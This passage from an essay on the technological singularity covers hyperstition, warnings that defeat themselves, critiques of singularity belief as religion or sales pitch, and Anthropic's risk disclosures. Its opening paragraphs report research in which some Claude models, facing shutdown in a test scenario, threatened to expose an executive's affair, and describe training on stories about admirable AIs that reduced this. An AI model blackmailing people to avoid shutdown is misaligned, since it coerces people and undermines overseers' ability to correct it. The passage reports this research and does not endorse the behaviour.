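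*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of much more capable models at Anthropic. In one, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers suspected that when a situation is unlike anything in its safety training, a model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs usually do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

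They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of which involved blackmail. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of training on such documents persisted after reinforcement learning. By comparison, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The reduction was larger when the examples also explained the AI's reasons.

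This is good evidence that stories can change how a capable model behaves. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones. They also say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind AIs might have the same effect.

Land expected hyperstition to help machines escape human control, but some of the people doing this work are using it to keep machines under control. Tice and colleagues thank one such group, called Hyperstition, which collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of the experiments.

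These experiments bear on whether people would keep control of a singularity, but they don't show whether one will happen, because none of them is about how fast AI improves. A model trained on many stories about runaway self-improvement may be more likely to attempt it, but the stories don't make the model better at engineering.

### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

A forecast can also make itself false, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Their warning helped persuade governments to agree in 1987 to cut production of these gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

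That warning worked partly because only a few companies made the gases, and they could develop substitutes. Only a few companies also build the most advanced AI, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy the people who want it.

In June 2026 two Anthropic employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI was heading toward recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a more guarded statement from Anthropic, that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively.

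People who read that superintelligence is near and dangerous may conclude that nobody should build it, which helps to make the forecast false. But if they think others will build it anyway, they may conclude that a careful company should build it first, and so help to bring it about. Which conclusion they reach depends largely on whether they believe an agreement not to build it is possible, so Land and Mechanize's founders make such an agreement a little less likely each time they persuade someone that it can't happen.

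When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, they also remove the evidence that it would have happened. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. If governments permanently stopped AI research, nobody would find out whether an intelligence explosion had been possible.

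### A religion or a sales pitch?

Some critics think the singularity is a religious story in technical language. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, where people will live in new and better bodies. Geraci also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray compared Kurzweil with Victorian spiritualists and Russian revolutionaries who hoped science would defeat death.

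The comparison fits Kurzweil well. He hopes to live until technology can keep him alive forever, and he has saved his late father's papers so that an AI can one day imitate his father. It fits Good much less well, because eternal life isn't part of his argument and he wasn't sure that humanity would end up better off.

One version of the charge is testable. If people believe in the singularity because they are afraid of dying, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just in time to save them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 against a collection of forecasts of human-level AI and found no such pattern. They did find that forecasters tended to predict dates fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't suggest that the forecasters were afraid of death.

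In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements overlap and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. One real link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the acronym also groups people who want opposite things, since many effective altruists want to slow AI down and many singularitarians once wanted to speed it up.

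Gebru and Torres's better argument is that a system that is supposed to do everything can't be tested against a stated purpose, as engineers test a bridge or a drug. They would rather build AI for particular tasks. Their argument doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from, and it would be a sensible objection to how companies develop AI even if the singularity were certain.

Maréchal calls the belief system a cult and "bonkers". She describes the superintelligence its members expect as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent. That is easy to ridicule, but Good's argument only needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines. She is more convincing about politics, where she complains that officials treat it as settled that AI will transform everything and that the public can only adapt. If everyone accepts this, nobody will ask the public to decide whether it should happen.

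Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, thinks talk of doom is partly a sales pitch, and cites Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophe. Such warnings can work as advertisements because a product that could end the world must be powerful.

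Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, however, and lawyers tend to include anything a shareholder might later sue over. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section was about 70,000 words long, compared with about 50,000 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that isn't seen as a threat to human survival. Still, Amodei very probably means what he says about the dangers of AI, since he was already publishing research on them in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

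The problem remains even when people sincerely believe their claims. Biggs describes how homeopaths might prosper without lying to anyone. Those who believe most strongly in their remedies inspire the most confidence, so their patients feel better and they get more business, while doubtful colleagues give up. Investors may have selected the heads of AI companies in the same way, giving billions to founders who truly expected superintelligence but not to equally able people with more modest expectations.

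The usual reply to these critics is that where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis, but Lemaître was right that the universe had been hot, dense and small. Similarly, an intelligence explosion could happen even if everyone who predicted it was motivated by religious hope or financial interest.

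The critics do give good reason to discount believers' claims when there is no other evidence. That reasoning applies to Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, because the announcement was a forecast in a filing for a share sale.
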